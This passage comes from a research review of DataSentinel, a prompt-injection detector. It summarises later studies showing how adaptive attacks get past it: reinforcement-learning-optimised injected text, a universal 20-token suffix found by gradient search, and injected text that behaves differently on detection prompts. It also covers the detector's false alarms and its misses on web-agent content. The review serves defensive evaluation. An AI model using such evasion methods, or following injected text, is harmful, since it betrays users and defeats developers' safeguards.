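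A defender could instead keep the detection instruction's template secret. Choudhary and colleagues think an attacker could get around this, because a detection instruction has an answer fixed in advance, while the answer to a real request depends on the data. Injected text that made a model behave differently in the two cases would work without the exact template. They didn't test this attack, and it seems harder to write than one that relies on a known sentence.

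They also consider running the detector on every slice of a document, since one slice might contain the injected task without the condition around it. But the attacker could word the task so that no slice looked like a plain injection. Checking every slice would also take a lot of compute, because a document of 100 sentences has 5,050 slices of consecutive sentences, and each would need its own model call.

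They recommend no longer requiring g to follow the attacker's instructions. The detector would then be an ordinary classifier, which they suggest basing on signals from inside the model, such as which parts of the input it attends to. This would remove the ε₂ term, though classifiers have their own weaknesses.

### Attacks found by search

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested twelve defences, including DataSentinel, against attackers who adapted to each one (*The Attacker Moves Second*). They attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning. A language model proposed text to place before the data, received a score for how well it worked, and learned from the scores to propose better text.

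Nasr and colleagues used two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and tried to redirect the model from each to the other. The redirected model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, about as high as with no defence, and the detector missed every attack. In the example they print, the injected text presents the attacker's task as the main one and the user's task as a step towards it, rather than telling the model to abandon the user's task. Two short labelling tasks are a small sample, but the detector's complete failure on both is unlikely to be chance.

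This result is possible even though DataSentinel was trained against optimised attacks, because its minimax objective covers only the texts that the simulated attacker could find and places no limit on the loss for any other text.

Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that adversarial training in general has produced meaningful robustness only when developers optimise the attacks during training, and then only against the space of attacks they search. DataSentinel was trained against optimised attacks, which is an advantage over defences trained on a fixed list. But the search was narrow, because the simulated attacker could change only a separator. DataFlip rewrites the instruction itself, and the attacker in the reinforcement learning test can do so too.

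The same limit is less serious for image classifiers, because researchers usually assume an attacker can alter each pixel only slightly, and they train the classifier against that same set of alterations. The owner of a web page faces no comparable restriction on what they can write.

A white-box attack from May 2026 also used prompts unlike those in the training set, but with a much smaller change. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) used greedy coordinate gradient, the search method from DataSentinel's training, to find a single 20-token ending for injected prompts. DataSentinel caught every injected prompt without the ending but missed 96.5% with it. The test used 600 prompts for each of six injected tasks, and the miss rate ranged from 90% for sentiment analysis to 100% for spam detection. The attacker didn't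 need to know the key and could reuse the same ending on prompts that weren't used in the search.

This attack had an easier goal than the optimised one in the DataSentinel paper, because Datta and colleagues counted only whether the text passed the detector, not whether f then did the injected task. They were also promoting a competing defence, SONAR, which deletes suspicious sentences. Even so, their result is far from the miss rate of at most 6% that the DataSentinel paper reports for most target tasks.

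One of those authors, Jinyuan Jia, later co-wrote *PIArena*, which lists DataSentinel among the defences that developers reported as effective but later work found to be limited, citing the study by Nasr and colleagues. *PIArena* also notes that when the attacker's task matches the user's, prompt injection can become disinformation, a problem that a better detector may not solve. For example, if a user asks which product is best, a page can give a false answer without containing any instruction for a detector to find.

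### Instructions that are not attacks

Clean documents can also contain instructions that help the model do its job. A grammar-checking tool might return an instruction for a writing assistant to simplify long sentences, and a shopping tool might return coupons with advice to apply them at checkout. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) call these aligned instructions and argue that existing detectors mistake them for attacks. Two of the team, Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong, had also worked on DataSentinel.

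Known-answer detection can't make this distinction reliably because g never receives the target instruction, only the data and the instruction to repeat the key. For example, advice to simplify long sentences is useful if the user wants help with an essay, but it interferes with the task if the user asked for an exact transcript, and g receives the same prompt in both cases.

Jia and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, using GPT-4o to write examples for 80 agents in eight fields such as coding, shopping and teaching. In the indirect tests, the attack came in a tool's response, and half of the clean responses contained aligned instructions. Across the eight fields, DataSentinel's false positive rate ranged from 0.00 to 0.48 and its false negative rate from 0.00 to 0.31.

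DataSentinel's false positive rate was high in only two fields, entertainment and language, and at most 0.06 in the other six. The published rates combine clean responses with and without instructions. But even if every false alarm in those six fields came from a response with an aligned instruction, DataSentinel would have flagged at most 12% of such responses. So it doesn't flag every instruction as an attack, and the lack of a target instruction can't fully explain its errors.

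In the direct tests, the attacker was the user, who tried to make an agent break the rules its developer had set. DataSentinel did much worse in these tests, with false positive rates of 0.18 to 0.66 and false negative rates of 0.31 to 0.73. In four of the eight fields, it flagged legitimate messages more often than attacks. The method is poorly suited to this setting because a user's message is normally itself an instruction. For example, one of the benchmark's clean messages is a request for a Python function.

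The comparison also favours AlignSentinel, which made almost no errors, because its developers wrote the benchmark and trained their detector on other agents from the same fields. They retrained the competing detectors that needed training, except DataSentinel, because its training code wasn't public. DataSentinel might have done better with retraining. The results still matter to a developer who plans to use the released model as it is.

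*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), another paper that introduces a rival method, reports that DataSentinel had similar problems with users' messages. For an assistant limited to recipes, DataSentinel flagged 37% to 40% of permitted questions and missed 3% to 39% of attacks. The paper also tests it on two agents with narrower rules: a careers adviser that must not reveal its own instructions and a factory monitor that may only read data. DataSentinel raised no false alarms for either, but missed 4% to 51% of attacks on the careers adviser and 50% to 90% on the factory monitor.

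False alarms can make an application nearly useless even without an attacker. Datta and colleagues ran Llama 3 on 208 everyday tasks, each with accompanying text that contained no attack. Without a defence, the model scored 95.9% for completing the tasks. The score fell to 22.4% when DataSentinel screened the text, presumably because the detector blocked most of the clean inputs.

They also report that DataSentinel stopped every attack in the benchmark from its original tests, but only by refusing all inputs. This criticism is unfair because every input in that test contained an attack, so a perfect detector would also have refused them all.

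### Text from web pages

A web agent browses sites and acts on them for its user, so it reads a lot of text written by strangers. For *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues collected 991 malicious passages from published attacks on such agents, along with 2,707 clean ones. Yuqi Jia and Gong were again co-authors, but this paper compares existing detectors and doesn't promote a new one.

DataSentinel caught 18% of the malicious passages and flagged 1% of the clean ones. Its detection rate varied widely by attack, from 98% for hidden page elements that told the agent to enter personal information to zero for pop-ups and for malicious posts on Reddit and GitLab. The strongest single detector, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught 28% of the malicious passages overall.

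Part of the reason is that 390 of the malicious passages contained no explicit instruction, and DataSentinel caught none of these. A misleading image caption or form label can steer an agent without telling it to do anything. DataSentinel relies on g obeying an injected instruction, so it is unlikely to flag such text. But it also caught only about 30% of the 601 passages that did contain an explicit instruction.

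A false alarm is more likely on a whole web page than on a single passage, because a page usually contains several passages. In the set of comments and issue reports, DataSentinel flagged 2% of clean passages, and each page had about 6.7 passages. If the errors are independent, about 13% of clean pages would trigger at least one alarm. Wang and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per text for DataSentinel, compared with about 0.05 seconds for two small classifiers. At DataSentinel's speed, a typical page from this set would take nearly ten seconds unless the checks ran in parallel.

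### Finding the injected passage

PromptLocate adapts DataSentinel to work on fragments of a document. It is meant to find the injected passage so that the application can delete it and keep the rest.

Datta and colleagues tested PromptLocate alongside DataSentinel. On clean data in the everyday tasks, Llama 3 scored 93.0% with PromptLocate and 22.4% with DataSentinel. When they added attacks, 2% to 11% succeeded, and the model still scored 80% to 93% on the user's task.

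PromptLocate was less effective on BIPIA, a benchmark whose injected prompts can appear anywhere in emails, code and other documents. Attacks in emails succeeded 34.5% of the time with PromptLocate and 32.5% with no defence. For code, PromptLocate lowered the rate from 83.0% to 59.5%. DataSentinel did better on both, with 17.0% for emails and 46.0% for code, though it had the advantage that it could block the whole input. Datta and colleagues attribute PromptLocate's weak results to its training, which relied heavily on the same benchmark used for DataSentinel.

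PromptLocate's detector also has to react to injected instructions, so an attack that makes g return its key might also hide a passage from PromptLocate. The application would then pass that passage on as clean text.
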